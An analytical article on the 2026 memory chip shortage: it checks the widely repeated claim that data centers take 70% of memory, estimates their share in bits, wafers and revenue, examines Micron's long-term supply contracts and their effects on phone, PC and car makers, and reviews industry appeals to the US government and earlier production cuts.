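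### Where the 70% came from

Citing TrendForce, Christopher Mims wrote in the Wall Street Journal on January 16, 2026, that data centers, "both conventional and for AI", would consume more than 70% of the high-end memory chips made that year. He added that data centers would take even more if they could.

Tom's Hardware's *Data centers will consume 70 percent of memory chips made in 2026* left out "high-end" and changed "more than 70%" to "up to 70 percent". Windows Central's *AI-driven RAM shortages threaten more than just the PC market*, which credited Tom's Hardware, kept "high-end" in the text but not the headline, and narrowed the claim to DRAM and AI data centers. Tech4Gamers' *Data Centers Will Eat Up 70% Of Memory Chips Made This Year* (2026) attributed the 70% to hyperscalers alone. In May, MUFG's *Memory Chip Shortages Ripple Through Markets* (2026) put AI infrastructure's share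 of memory demand at about 70%.

| Outlet | Who takes the memory | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | All data centers | More than 70% of high-end memory chips |
| Tom's Hardware | All data centers | Up to 70% of all memory |
| Windows Central | AI data centers | 70% of high-end DRAM |
| Tech4Gamers | Hyperscalers' data centers | 70% of all memory chips |
| MUFG | AI infrastructure | About 70% of memory demand |

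MUFG cites Bloomberg, so its figure may have a different origin. Tom's Hardware repeated its own shorter version on May 1. In the comments on its January article, a reader had asked whether the 70% included NAND flash and what the share had been in earlier years. Mims's article doesn't answer either question.

### What "high-end" could mean

Mims didn't define the term, but wrote elsewhere in the article that Micron was dropping its PC memory brand to concentrate on "high-end memory for AI". TrendForce (2026) used a similar phrase in an article dated the same day, which said the three big manufacturers were giving their advanced production lines to "high-end server DRAM and HBM".

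"High-end" memory must include some chips that don't go to data centers, presumably the newer kinds of DRAM in phones and PCs. If it meant only server DRAM and HBM, data centers would take nearly all of it. The category probably excludes the older kinds of DRAM that, as Mims noted, makers of car electronics and telecom equipment often need.

In August, TrendForce estimated that HBM and server modules would make up 51% of DRAM bits in 2026. If all of that is high-end and equals the 70% of high-end memory in TrendForce's January forecast, then high-end memory is about 73% of all DRAM (51 ÷ 0.70), and older or cheaper types are the other 27%. That is plausible, but the calculation is rough because the forecasts are seven months apart and the January one may also cover NAND.

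### Counting in bits

In March, Micron forecast that data centers would account for more than 50% of DRAM and NAND demand for the first time in 2026. The forecast covered the "total addressable market", meaning everything customers would buy from the industry, measured in bits.

Data centers' share of memory demand is close to their share of output, even though customers in a shortage want more than they receive. TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall 1–2% short of demand in 2026. Even if data centers bore the entire shortfall, their share of output would be about one percentage point lower than their share of demand.

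It's harder to tell whether Micron meant that data centers had passed 50% in DRAM and NAND separately, or in the two added together. A phone with 8 GB of DRAM and 128 GB of storage has 16 times as much NAND as DRAM. A combined total would include so much more NAND than DRAM that the 50% would mostly reflect solid-state drives.

Other forecasts are consistent with data centers taking most of the world's NAND in 2026. TrendForce expects demand for enterprise SSDs to grow by more than 80% in 2026, while Micron expects total NAND shipments to grow by about 20%. At those rates, data centers' share of NAND would be about 1.5 times its 2025 level (1.8 ÷ 1.2), so it would exceed 50% if it was more than a third in 2025.

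For DRAM, TrendForce's 51% is more precise because TrendForce specifies the products it counts, HBM and RDIMMs (the standard server memory modules). TrendForce estimated in June that HBM makes up 9%, which leaves about 42% for RDIMMs. Some RDIMMs go into workstations, so the 51% slightly overstates data centers' share.

A larger error makes the 51% too low. The figure leaves out the low-power DRAM in Nvidia's AI racks, which isn't on RDIMMs, and the graphics memory that some AI processors use instead of HBM.

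According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 rack has about 17 TB of low-power DRAM and 20 TB of HBM. A Vera Rubin rack has 28 TB and 20.7 TB, even after Nvidia cut its low-power DRAM. If half of the world's HBM went into racks like these, counting their low-power DRAM would add four to six percentage points to data centers' share of DRAM bits, bringing it to 55–57%.

That omission should become more important. Micron has sent customers samples of a 256 GB low-power module, of a type called SOCAMM, that allows 2 TB per main processor, four times as much as a year earlier. TrendForce expects SOCAMMs to add substantially to the memory in each server in 2027.

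### From bits to wafers

Data centers use more factory capacity than their share of bits suggests, because HBM takes more wafers per bit than ordinary DRAM. TrendForce expected HBM to take 22% of DRAM wafers at the three largest makers by the end of 2026 and to supply 9% of the bits. Ordinary DRAM would take the other 78% of wafers and supply 91% of the bits, or about 0.86 points of wafers for each percentage point of bits.

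| | Share of DRAM bits | Share of DRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 9% | 22% |
| Server modules | 42% | 36% |
| **HBM and server modules** | **51%** | **58%** |
| All other DRAM | 49% | 42% |

Early in the year, TrendForce forecast that HBM would take 23% of wafers. If each bit of HBM takes as much capacity as three bits of ordinary memory, that puts data centers' share of wafers at 59%. An average for the whole year would be closer to 57%, because HBM's share was only 18% at the end of 2025. If low-power DRAM adds four points to data centers' share of bits, it adds more than three points to their share of wafers, for a total of about 61%.

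These results may be a little high. TrendForce's HBM percentages cover only the three largest makers, while the 51% covers the whole industry, and smaller makers produce mostly ordinary DRAM. The calculation also assumes that every wafer of ordinary DRAM holds the same number of bits. Manufacturers often make older types with older processes that fit fewer bits on each wafer, so those types use more of the industry's capacity than the table shows.

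The shorter version of the 70% claim is therefore still unsupported when counted in wafers. If HBM uses 22% of DRAM wafers, data centers would have to take about 65% of DRAM bits to use 70% of the wafers.

Data centers' share of memory chips will rise somewhat in 2027. TrendForce expects the combined supply of HBM and server DRAM to grow by 27%. If total DRAM output grew by 22%, their share of bits would rise from 51% to 53%. Their share of wafers would grow about twice as much, to 62%, if HBM took 30% of wafers and supplied 13% of bits, as TrendForce forecasts for the end of 2027.

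### How large is the memory market?

Calculating data centers' share of memory spending requires the total value of memory sales, and forecasts of that total changed a great deal during 2026.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, before May | – | $552 billion | $843 billion |
| TechInsights, April | $203 billion | $706 billion | – |
| TrendForce, May | $225 billion | $889 billion | More than $1,280 billion |
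| Gartner, August | $220 billion | $837 billion | $1,076 billion |
| DIGITIMES, December | – | $961 billion | – |

The April forecast is from TechInsights' *McClean Report April 2026* (2026). The 2025 figures from TechInsights and TrendForce are calculated from the firms' published growth rates.

TrendForce raised its forecast for the 2026 memory market by 61% in May, so comparing a recent estimate of spending with an older estimate of the market gives a share that is far too high. For example, $417 billion of memory purchases is 47% of the May forecast but 76% of the previous one.

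Sales so far suggest that even TrendForce's May forecast of $618.7 billion in DRAM revenue for the year was too low. Evertiq, citing TrendForce's data, reported revenue of $97 billion in the first quarter and $154.7 billion in the second. With $192.6 billion in the third, the nine-month total is $444 billion. The forecast would leave just $174 billion for the fourth quarter, a drop of nearly 10% from the third, while contract prices are still rising.

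A bigger problem with Gartner's forecast is that its growth rates for DRAM and NAND imply about $550 billion of DRAM sales in 2026. DRAM revenue would have to fall by almost half in the fourth quarter for the year's total to be that low.

If DRAM revenue instead rises by 10% in the fourth quarter, the year's total will be about $656 billion. Adding TrendForce's $270.6 billion for NAND brings the memory market to roughly $930 billion, between TrendForce's May forecast and the one from DIGITIMES.

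### Counting in money

In early August, TrendForce forecast that the nine large cloud companies it tracks would spend $886.7 billion in 2026. If 47% of that goes to memory, they will spend $417 billion on memory, which is also 47% of the $889.3 billion memory market that TrendForce forecast in May. The two percentages match only because the companies' budgets happen to be almost as large as the whole memory market.

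The inputs come from different months. Evertiq's $886.7 billion figure was based on a TrendForce forecast that spending would grow about 90%, while the 47% came three weeks later, with a forecast of 98%. Updating the inputs changes the result little because the budgets and the market have both grown. With TrendForce's October figure of $957 billion and a market of $930 billion, the nine companies' share is 48%.

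The same method gives 71% for 2027. TrendForce forecast in August that capital spending would rise 50% and that 68% of the total would go to memory, which would mean $904 billion of purchases in a $1.28 trillion market. The result is close to the 70% from January, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 71% is for a different year, measures money, and covers nine buyers instead of all data centers. It also depends on the 68%, which is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's other forecasts.

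The 47% for 2026 also looks too high, at least for the American companies. If memory takes a third of the nine companies' budgets, they will spend $319 billion on it, or 34% of the market.

Counterpoint forecast that servers, counting all buyers, would account for 56% of memory revenue in 2026. If the nine companies account for 34% of the market, they would be buying about 60% of server memory. Smaller cloud firms, other businesses and governments would account for the remaining 22 points of servers' 56% share. Hyperscalers similarly provided 56% of Nvidia's data center sales in the October quarter.

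Data centers' share is no larger in money than in wafers, partly because of HBM's price. TrendForce calculated that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM has brought in less revenue than a wafer of 64 GB server modules. Makers set most HBM prices once a year, so HBM became less profitable as other DRAM prices rose.

### What Micron's sales show

Of the three big makers, only Micron separates data centers from other customers in the reports discussed here. In the quarter that ended on September 3, its two data center units brought in $34.3 billion of its $54.2 billion in revenue, according to figures in Mynavi News' *Micronの超絶決算が継続中。年間売上高は1年で3.6倍、粗利益率は86.8%まで上昇* (2026).

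| Quarter | Data centers | Phones and PCs |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 2025 | 54% | 33% |
| December 2025–February 2026 | 56% | 32% |
| March–May 2026 | About 60% | About 28% |
| June–early September 2026 | 63% | 24% |

The rest went mainly to makers of cars and industrial equipment. The March–May percentages are approximate because total revenue for the quarter is calculated from Micron's annual figure.

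Data centers' share rose by nine percentage points in a year, mostly after February. Until then, higher prices had kept revenue from phones and PCs growing almost as fast as revenue from data centers, even though the phone and PC unit shipped fewer bits.

That unit's shipments fell again in the latest quarter, and no other unit's did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. The unit also had the highest operating margin (the share of revenue left after production and running costs), at 88%, compared with 76% for the cloud unit.

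Because of that difference, data centers account for more of Micron's costs than of its sales:

| Unit | Revenue | Operating margin | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory | $16.3 billion | 76% | $3.9 billion |
| Core data center | $18.0 billion | 85% | $2.7 billion |
| Mobile and client | $13.1 billion | 88% | $1.6 billion |
| Automotive and embedded | About $6.8 billion | 79% | $1.4 billion |

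The two data center units account for $6.6 billion of the $9.6 billion in costs, or 69%. Of these measures for 2026, this is the closest to 70%, but it covers only one company and includes research and administration as well as manufacturing.

Micron's 63% is probably higher than the industry average, because Micron has given up its consumer PC brand and some other makers sell much less to data centers. The figure is still reasonably consistent with Counterpoint's 56% for the whole market.

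### How much lower was the share before?

Micron's phrase "for the first time" means that data centers' share of bits was no more than 50% in any earlier year. On the June call, Micron said it expected data center shipments of DRAM and NAND in 2026 to be more than double those in 2024.

Suppose the whole industry shipped 20% more bits in 2025 and 22% more in 2026. The 2026 rate is close to Micron's forecast, while the 2025 rate is an assumption. Starting from 100 units in 2024, the change would be:

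| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 37 | 73 |
| Everyone else | 63 | 73 |
| Total | 100 | 146 |

Data centers' share would have been about 37% in 2024. They would have taken almost four-fifths of the additional memory since then, but everyone else would still have received about 16% more than in 2024. A larger share for data centers doesn't by itself mean that other customers received less.

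The example assumes that data centers take exactly half the market in 2026 and that shipments to them are twice the 2024 level, but Micron expected both figures to be higher. If data centers took 55% in 2026 after shipments to them doubled, their 2024 share would be 40% and growth in shipments to everyone else would fall to about 10%.

Counterpoint's figure for servers' share of memory revenue rose from 37% to 56% in one year. Because this is a share of revenue, the rise also reflects changes in prices. The figure shouldn't be combined with Micron's in one series.

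### Data centers, AI servers and hyperscalers

Micron's 50% figure includes both traditional and AI servers. Data centers used traditional servers long before the AI boom, and they are still buying more of them. In June, Micron expected shipments of traditional servers to grow by a mid-teens percentage in 2026 and shipments of AI servers to grow faster.

AI alone takes a smaller share than data centers as a whole. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites an estimate by the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that AI will take nearly 20% of that capacity, counted in equivalent wafers. The estimate is based on about 3 exabytes (3 million TB) of high-speed memory for cloud AI in 2026.

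Counterpoint's figures allow a check on the newspaper's estimate. Dividing third-quarter DRAM revenue of nearly $200 billion, as reported by TechRadar, by an average price of about $15 per gigabyte gives shipments of 13 exabytes, or around 50 exabytes a year. The three exabytes forecast in December would be 6% of that. If each bit of high-speed memory displaces three ordinary bits, the share rises to 18%, close to the newspaper's estimate. TrendForce later put HBM at 9% of bits, which would be about 4.5 exabytes, so AI's use of fast memory may have exceeded the December forecast.

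AI servers also need ordinary DRAM and SSDs, which the Commercial Times estimate excludes. A rough way to include them is to start with what companies spend on servers. TrendForce expects AI servers to make up 75% of the value of all servers in 2026. If memory is 30% of the cost of an AI server and 70% of the cost of an ordinary one, then out of every $100 spent on servers:

- **AI servers** account for $22.50 of memory (30% of $75).
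- **Ordinary servers** account for $17.50 of memory (70% of $25).

AI servers would therefore use 56% of server memory by value. Servers as a whole have 56% of the memory market in Counterpoint's forecast, so AI servers would have about 31% of the whole market. This estimate is approximate because the 30% and 70% come from different analysts at different times, and ordinary servers may also be running software for AI agents.

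Gartner estimates that AI data centers will account for 36.5% of semiconductor revenue in 2026. This is close to that 31%, but it includes processors and networking chips as well as memory.

CSIS notes that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reportedly secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data center project, about 40% of global output. That is the maximum under agreements from 2025, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI received in 2026. It is also nearly twice the share of wafers that TrendForce expected all HBM to use by the end of 2026. Adding the 40% to cloud companies' purchases could count some memory twice, because OpenAI runs its models partly in data centers that cloud companies own.

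The hyperscalers buy both AI and ordinary servers, but so do thousands of other organizations. The table shows how much of a $930 billion memory market different buyers would account for, depending on memory's share of their capital spending.

| Buyer | Capital spending, 2026 | If memory is 30% | If memory is a third | If memory is 47% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine large cloud companies | $957 billion | 31% | 34% | 48% |
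| Four hyperscalers | $730 billion | 24% | 26% | 37% |
| Amazon | $220 billion | 7% | 8% | 11% |

A third is the most plausible of these for the four hyperscalers, and it would give them about 26% of the market. They use more memory than that because they also rent computing capacity from other companies, whose memory purchases don't appear in the hyperscalers' budgets.

Amazon's share is probably at the lower end of its range, because part of its budget pays for warehouses and satellites. Its original $200 billion plan, which appeared alongside the 70% figure in the May reports, would buy roughly 6–7% of the world's memory if 30% to a third of the spending went to memory.

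## How did the hyperscalers secure supply, and who went short?

Cloud companies secured memory by accepting steep price increases and, from the spring of 2026, by signing multi-year contracts. They still received less than they wanted. Makers of cheap phones and laptops were worse off because they couldn't absorb the higher prices. The contracts also pushed later price increases onto buyers that hadn't signed one.

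### How memory makers decide who gets chips

In a shortage, a memory maker decides how much each customer can buy as well as what it pays. The process has roughly four steps:

1. **Guidance.** Around the middle of the year, the maker tells customers how much it expects to supply in the next one. In mid-2026, that guidance led TrendForce to estimate that the supply of server modules would grow by only 15–20% in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026).
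2. **Volumes.** The maker and each large customer agree on an amount. Micron's older agreements often covered one year, with forecasts for later ones, as MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart* reported.
3. **Products.** The maker divides its wafers among products, partly by comparing how much revenue each would bring in per wafer. Because HBM yields only a third as many bits per wafer, it has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same amount.
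4. **Prices.** Each quarter the maker quotes a price and the customer negotiates. In late 2025, Samsung made aggressive quotes for server DRAM. TrendForce then forecast a 43–48% rise for the quarter, far more than for PC DRAM, according to a report outline from GII Research.

Suppliers put servers ahead of PCs and phones, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* (2026). TrendForce also found that, among server buyers, the Korean and American suppliers were concentrating their capacity on their most important cloud customers.

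Price alone doesn't explain that order. From March through May 2026, Micron had a gross margin of 87% in its phone and PC unit and 83% in its cloud unit. For each dollar of production cost, it took in about $7.70 from phone and PC makers and $5.90 from cloud customers. Yet it shipped fewer bits to phone and PC makers than in the previous quarter, and more to cloud customers.

Micron may have accepted lower margins to keep customers it expects to grow for years. Phone and PC makers also ordered cautiously because they had raised retail prices and were selling fewer devices, according to TrendForce's *3Q26 Memory Price Forecast* (2026). Shipments to them therefore fell partly because high memory prices led them to order less.

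### Why a cloud company can pay more than a phone maker

In April, SemiAnalysis expected the open-market price of phone DRAM to pass $10 per gigabyte that quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. Contract prices had already more than tripled since early 2025. At $10 per gigabyte, the 8 GB in a typical phone would cost $80, compared with about $27 at a third of that price.

The table compares a $300 phone with a $60,000 server that contains $15,000 of memory and lasts six years. Memory prices triple in both cases. The phone maker's 5% profit margin and the server's revenue and running costs are made up for the example.

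| | Phone, before | Phone, after | Server per year, before | Server per year, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 | $300 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Memory | $27 | $80 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Other costs | $258 | $258 | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| Profit | $15 | −$38 | $12,000 | $7,000 |
| Memory's share of costs | 9% | 24% | 14% | 33% |

Memory is a larger share of the server's costs than of the phone's, but the cloud company would still lose $7,000 of profit a year by not buying the server. The phone maker has to raise the phone's price by $38 to break even, and some customers will then keep their old phones.

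A cloud company also loses more when it can't get enough memory. A Vera Rubin rack that might sell for $9.1 million can't run without roughly $610,000 of memory, so paying double for the memory may be cheaper than leaving the rack idle. That depends on customers continuing to pay for computing. In August, TrendForce found that cloud providers were still confident their revenue growth would support more spending.

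### What Micron's customers agreed to

Micron's supply agreements are the best documented. It announced its first five-year agreement in March and had signed 16 by June 24. At the end of May, Micron had just over $5 billion of minimum contracted revenue under these agreements, and those it signed in the next four weeks raised the total to about $100 billion, according to Micron's *MU Q3 2026 Earnings*.

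| | June 24 | September 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements signed | 16 | 26 |
| Customers' deposits and other financial commitments | $22 billion | $32 billion |
| Minimum contracted revenue | About $100 billion | About $150 billion |

The September amounts come from The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. By December 1, Micron had signed more agreements, some running to 2031 or later.

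Micron's first 16 supply agreements cover about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume over their term. Four of the customers are very large, three are medium-sized and nine are smaller companies in the car industry. Agreements with the car industry generally last three years, and the others typically run from 2026 through 2030.

*How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the four largest customers as hyperscalers. Micron called them only "very large", and its agreements also cover consumer electronics, so one of the four could be a device maker.

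The contracts are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer needs it. Customers also provide financial guarantees, which in June consisted of about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (payment guarantees from banks), according to S&P Global (2026). Micron will return the deposits, mostly in the second half of each contract, rather than treat them as advance payments for chips.

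The largest agreements have a maximum and a minimum price. Within that range, the price follows the market and changes every quarter, according to Futurum Research's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* (2026). For existing products, the maximum in the June agreements was the market price in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that a memory module cost $1,000 then and the minimum is $500:

| Market price | Customer pays |
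|---|---|
| $1,300 | $1,000 |
| $700 | $700 |
| $300 | $500 |

The $500 is an illustration, but Micron's accounts give a rough lower limit for the minimum price. At a gross margin of 85%, a $1,000 module costs about $150 to make. Lichtenberg puts Micron's best margin in any earlier cycle in the low 60s, and the minimum price is supposed to guarantee more than that. At a 62% margin, the module would sell for about $395, so the minimum should be at least 40% of the second-quarter price if production costs don't fall.

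Micron calculates the $150 billion total from the agreements' minimum volumes and minimum prices, so actual sales should be much higher unless prices collapse. The total is less than three times the company's revenue in its latest quarter alone.

The maximum price doesn't protect customers from every increase. Micron can negotiate higher prices for new products, such as the next generations of DRAM and HBM, and a five-year contract will probably cover several of those. Some agreements set a fixed price instead, and others guarantee only a volume. MarketBeat reported that customers who signed after the second quarter accepted higher maximums than earlier customers had.

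### Who paid the later price increases

Other suppliers had contracts like Micron's. In July, TrendForce reported that several American cloud companies had multi-year agreements that limited how much suppliers could charge them. It expected further price increases to fall mainly on customers without agreements and on extra orders from customers with them.

After North American cloud companies finished negotiating their agreements, they generally placed many extra orders for server modules. UDN, citing TrendForce, reports that these orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. SK hynix sharply raised its prices to cloud companies, and its average price rose the most of the three big makers.

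Some of those chips weren't needed immediately. According to TrendForce, a shortage of main processors had slowed server assembly in the second quarter, and DRAM was piling up at American cloud companies. The companies kept buying because they expected processors to become easier to get and memory to remain scarce in 2027.

By the fourth quarter, price limits applied to nearly half of DRAM purchases, which helped hold the expected rise in conventional DRAM prices to 10–15%. If half of purchases had a limit and their prices didn't rise at all, prices for the other half would have to rise by 20–30% to reach that average. The difference between the two halves would be smaller if some of the limited prices could also rise.

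### Nvidia's discount and AMD's weaker position

Nvidia buys so much memory that suppliers give it special treatment. According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis says Nvidia gets "very very preferred" DRAM prices, well below what hyperscalers pay. The low prices Nvidia pays also pull down market averages, which makes the shortage look milder than it is for other buyers.

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, doesn't get the same memory prices as Nvidia, sells far fewer processors and generally puts more memory in each one. The differences in price and memory size multiply. If an AMD processor had 50% more memory than Nvidia's and AMD paid 30% more per gigabyte, its memory would cost 95% more (1.5 × 1.3 = 1.95).

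Buyers who get a discount can still run short of chips. Memory makers were expected to supply only about 60% of the low-power DRAM that Nvidia wanted for 2027.

### The largest buyers were short too

Micron told investors that it could meet only half to two-thirds of some key customers' demand. Customers may ask for more than they need when they expect a supplier to cut their orders, so Micron was probably meeting a larger share of their actual needs.

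Still, customers were putting less DRAM in each server than Micron had expected so that they could ship more servers, which is hard to explain without a real shortage. Partly for this reason, Micron raised its forecast for growth in 2026 server shipments from a low-teens percentage in March to the high teens in June.

HBM was also in short supply. In June, customers were asking for more than Micron could supply through 2028, according to Futurum Research. By the end of September, Micron had agreements for most of its 2027 output.

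Manish Bhatia, Micron's president, called memory the main constraint on AI, ahead of processors and electricity. But some cloud companies had DRAM in storage while they waited for main processors.

### Phones, PCs and cars

In March, Micron warned that shipments of both PCs and smartphones could fall by a low double-digit percentage in 2026, partly because of memory shortages. By June it expected the companies selling them to increase their revenue anyway, as buyers of expensive devices accepted higher prices. If shipments fell by 12%, the average price would have to rise by almost 14% to keep revenue level.

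The effect on a device depends on its price and how much memory it has. The retail prices below are examples, and the DRAM costs exclude storage.

| Product | DRAM | DRAM cost before | DRAM cost in 2026 | Increase as a share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 phone | 8 GB | $27 | $80 | 18% |
| $1,000 phone | 12 GB | $40 | $120 | 8% |
| $800 laptop | 16 GB | $70 | $384 | 39% |
| $40,000 car | 16 GB | $53 | $160 | 0.3% |

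The phone and car rows use the $10 price and a third of that price. The laptop row uses the contract price of eight 16-gigabit DDR5 chips in October 2025 and September 2026. Large manufacturers may pay less, and those with stocks of older chips are affected by the increase later. According to DRAMeXchange, PC makers were less willing to accept another price rise in July because they had bought a lot of solid-state drives in the first half of 2026.

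The shortage hits cheap phones harder than expensive ones, which fits a forecast that there would be 22% fewer phones under $400 for the rest of 2026 and 2027. Representative Ro Khanna cited the forecast in a July letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) and wrote that some companies had raised the prices of their electronics by 15–25%.

Carmakers can easily afford another $107 of DRAM in a $40,000 car, but they can't finish the car if a chip is missing. High memory prices seem unlikely to reduce demand for an average car, although Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, grouped cars with phones as products for which they could. That is more plausible for a car that can drive itself in most conditions, which needs more than 300 GB of DRAM, or over $3,000 worth at $10 per gigabyte.

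Car companies also seem to have had more success securing supply, signing nine of Micron's first 16 agreements. Micron's shipments to its car and industrial customers fell in the winter but rose again from March through May, while shipments to phone and PC makers kept falling. Micron has also started making DDR4, an older kind of DRAM, in Virginia for cars, medical devices and other products that still use it.

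### How supply can fall by half while output grows

*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, October 27, 2026) reported that industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. That forecast can't refer to the makers' total output, because TrendForce expected DRAM shipments to keep growing in the fourth quarter, and Micron expects its supply to grow by a low-20s percentage in both 2027 and 2028.

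Revenue forecasts also suggest that shipments would not fall by 30–50%. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise by 15–20% in the fourth quarter. Even with that increase, such a fall in shipments would reduce revenue by 16–43%. Micron instead forecast that its revenue would rise by 13%, to $61.5 billion, in the quarter ending around November.

The cuts more likely apply to particular buyers or older products. This made-up example starts with 100 units of DRAM:

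| Buyers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 55 | 65 | +18% |
| Other buyers with long-term agreements | 25 | 27 | +8% |
| Everyone else | 20 | 13 | −35% |
| **Total** | **100** | **105** | **+5%** |

Output grows by 5%, but a small electronics company in the third row loses more than a third of its supply.

Evertiq reported that memory makers gave most of their additional capacity to servers in the second quarter, while total shipments grew only modestly. In July, DRAMeXchange found that the large makers were leaving the consumer DRAM market faster and cutting production. Taiwanese companies were making more DDR4, but not enough to make up for those cuts.

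### The June appeal to the Trump administration

On June 3, NCTA's *Industry Coalition Letter re Memory Shortage* (2026) asked the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to address an "urgent imbalance" in the memory market. The nine American trade associations that signed it represent cable and telecom companies, carmakers, medical device makers and retailers.

They warned of higher prices for electronics and internet equipment, possible disruption to the production of cars and medical devices, and late deliveries by government contractors, especially small ones. The letter has no estimates of lost production or sales, so it shows which industries were worried but not how badly the shortage had hurt them.

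The groups wanted the government to work with chipmakers and buyers so that memory supply "adequately serves all segments of the market". They didn't propose quotas or price controls. Their requests included:

- faster construction of memory factories in the United States and allied countries
- use of trade deals and the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidizes chip factories, to increase supply
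- quicker approval when a manufacturer of a regulated product has to switch to a different memory chip
- closer government monitoring of the memory market

Neither department immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal (2026). Some politicians wanted stronger measures. In April, Republican senator Bernie Moreno had already urged the Commerce Department to restrict memory chip exports until American carmakers had enough, according to his office (*Moreno Calls to Restrict Sale of Memory Chips Abroad*, 2026).

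In a July 1 letter, the trade group SEMI, whose members include Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, argued that government influence over prices or production would worsen the shortage, according to El Espectador's *Escasez de chips*. SEMI proposed tax relief for people buying phones and laptops and asked the administration to let long-term agreements continue. These agreements help chipmakers finance new factories, but they also reserve existing output for customers that can afford large commitments.

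Apple instead sought the administration's approval to buy memory from two Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist. On July 22, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the department would allow purchases from Chinese makers and how it planned to address the trade groups' concerns. He asked for an answer by August 15.

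## Did AI spending cause the shortage, or did the memory makers?

AI spending set off the shortage at a time when memory makers had almost no spare capacity. Data center orders explain why DRAM ran short when it did, while the makers' own decisions explain more of the shortage of NAND flash and older kinds of DRAM. A lawsuit accuses the three largest makers of colluding to restrict supply, but the court hasn't yet decided whether they did.

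### The case for demand

Buyers still had more bargaining power in May 2025, when Nvidia opened talks with the three big DRAM makers about its supply for 2026. Early HBM prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025. Bargaining power shifted toward the memory makers in the third quarter, when companies installed more AI servers than expected. Cloud companies responded by stocking up on DDR5 server memory and planning purchases for 2026 and 2027, according to TrendForce in I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*.

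The memory makers' big production cuts came more than two years before the market turned in the summer of 2025, so they can't explain why it turned then.

Growth was also concentrated in server products. On February 8, 2026, Lee, Schneider and Nakamura of Goldman Sachs forecast that DRAM demand would grow by 25% in 2026 and supply by 21%. The amounts in the table are calculated from their growth rates and market shares, with 2025 demand set at 100, and are rounded.

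| DRAM, in bits | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server DRAM | 40 | 55 | +39% |
| HBM | 7 | 12 | +76% |
| Everything else | 53 | 58 | +8% |
| **Total demand** | **100** | **125** | **+25%** |
| **Supply** | **99** | **119** | **+21%** |

Server DRAM and HBM account for about four-fifths of the growth in demand. Demand for the two together grows by 44%. Demand from phones grows by 7% and from PCs by 5%, down from rates in the high teens for both in the previous couple of years.

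Micron forecasts supply growth in the low 20s, close to Goldman's 21%. That would have been enough to meet demand if servers, phones and PCs had all kept growing at the high-teens pace.

Estimates of the shortfall vary more than estimates of supply. Goldman put the shortfall at 4.9% in February and 5.0% in June, as PWS reported, while TrendForce put it at 1–2% in July. Goldman's investment advice favored Samsung and SK hynix, and it does business with companies it covers. But even its higher figure is small compared with a tripling of prices.

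Memory makers had little warning. In its February update alone, Goldman raised its 2026 forecast for server DRAM demand by 6%. The increase equals about 2.5% of all DRAM demand, or half the shortfall.

### The 2022–23 downturn

Memory makers have often expanded in good years and suffered for it. After a shortage in 1993 and 1994, companies announced roughly 50 new factories in two years, and prices then fell by more than 60%. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) counts about 20 significant DRAM makers in the mid-1990s and three or four today.

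The latest slump began in 2022, after the pandemic boom in electronics. By early 2023 all three big makers were losing money on memory. SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed on April 7, 2023. Lee and colleagues estimate how much capacity the three had for DRAM other than HBM:

| End of year | Wafers per month | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,396,000 | – |
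| 2023 | 1,018,000 | −27% |
| 2024 | 1,184,000 | +16% |
| 2025 | 1,153,000 | −3% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 1,204,000 | +4% |

At the end of 2025, the three makers had 17% less capacity for ordinary DRAM than three years earlier. Most of the lost capacity had gone to HBM. TrendForce estimated that HBM then took 18% of their DRAM wafers, which would put their total capacity at about 1.41 million wafers a month. In 2022, HBM was only about 1% of DRAM demand and probably took 3% of their wafers, for a total of about 1.44 million a month.

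The two firms may count wafers differently, but the comparison suggests that the makers' total capacity hardly changed in three years. They produced more bits by improving their manufacturing processes and moved wafers to HBM because AI companies wanted it, but they built little extra capacity for a boom.

That left no spare supply. Goldman estimates that DRAM supply exceeded demand by 2.9% in 2023, then fell short by 0.9% in 2024 and 1.4% in 2025.

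### Cautious plans and full factories

In November 2025, with prices already climbing, the makers still planned only modest increases in investment. TrendForce's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026* (2025) gives these forecasts:

| Investment | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | $53.7 billion | $61.3 billion | +14% |
| NAND flash | $21.1 billion | $22.2 billion | +5% |

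The 2025 total was about a third of that year's memory sales. The 2026 plan would be only 9% of a $930 billion market, although nobody expected a market that large when the makers drew up the plan. TrendForce attributed the makers' caution partly to years of volatile markets.

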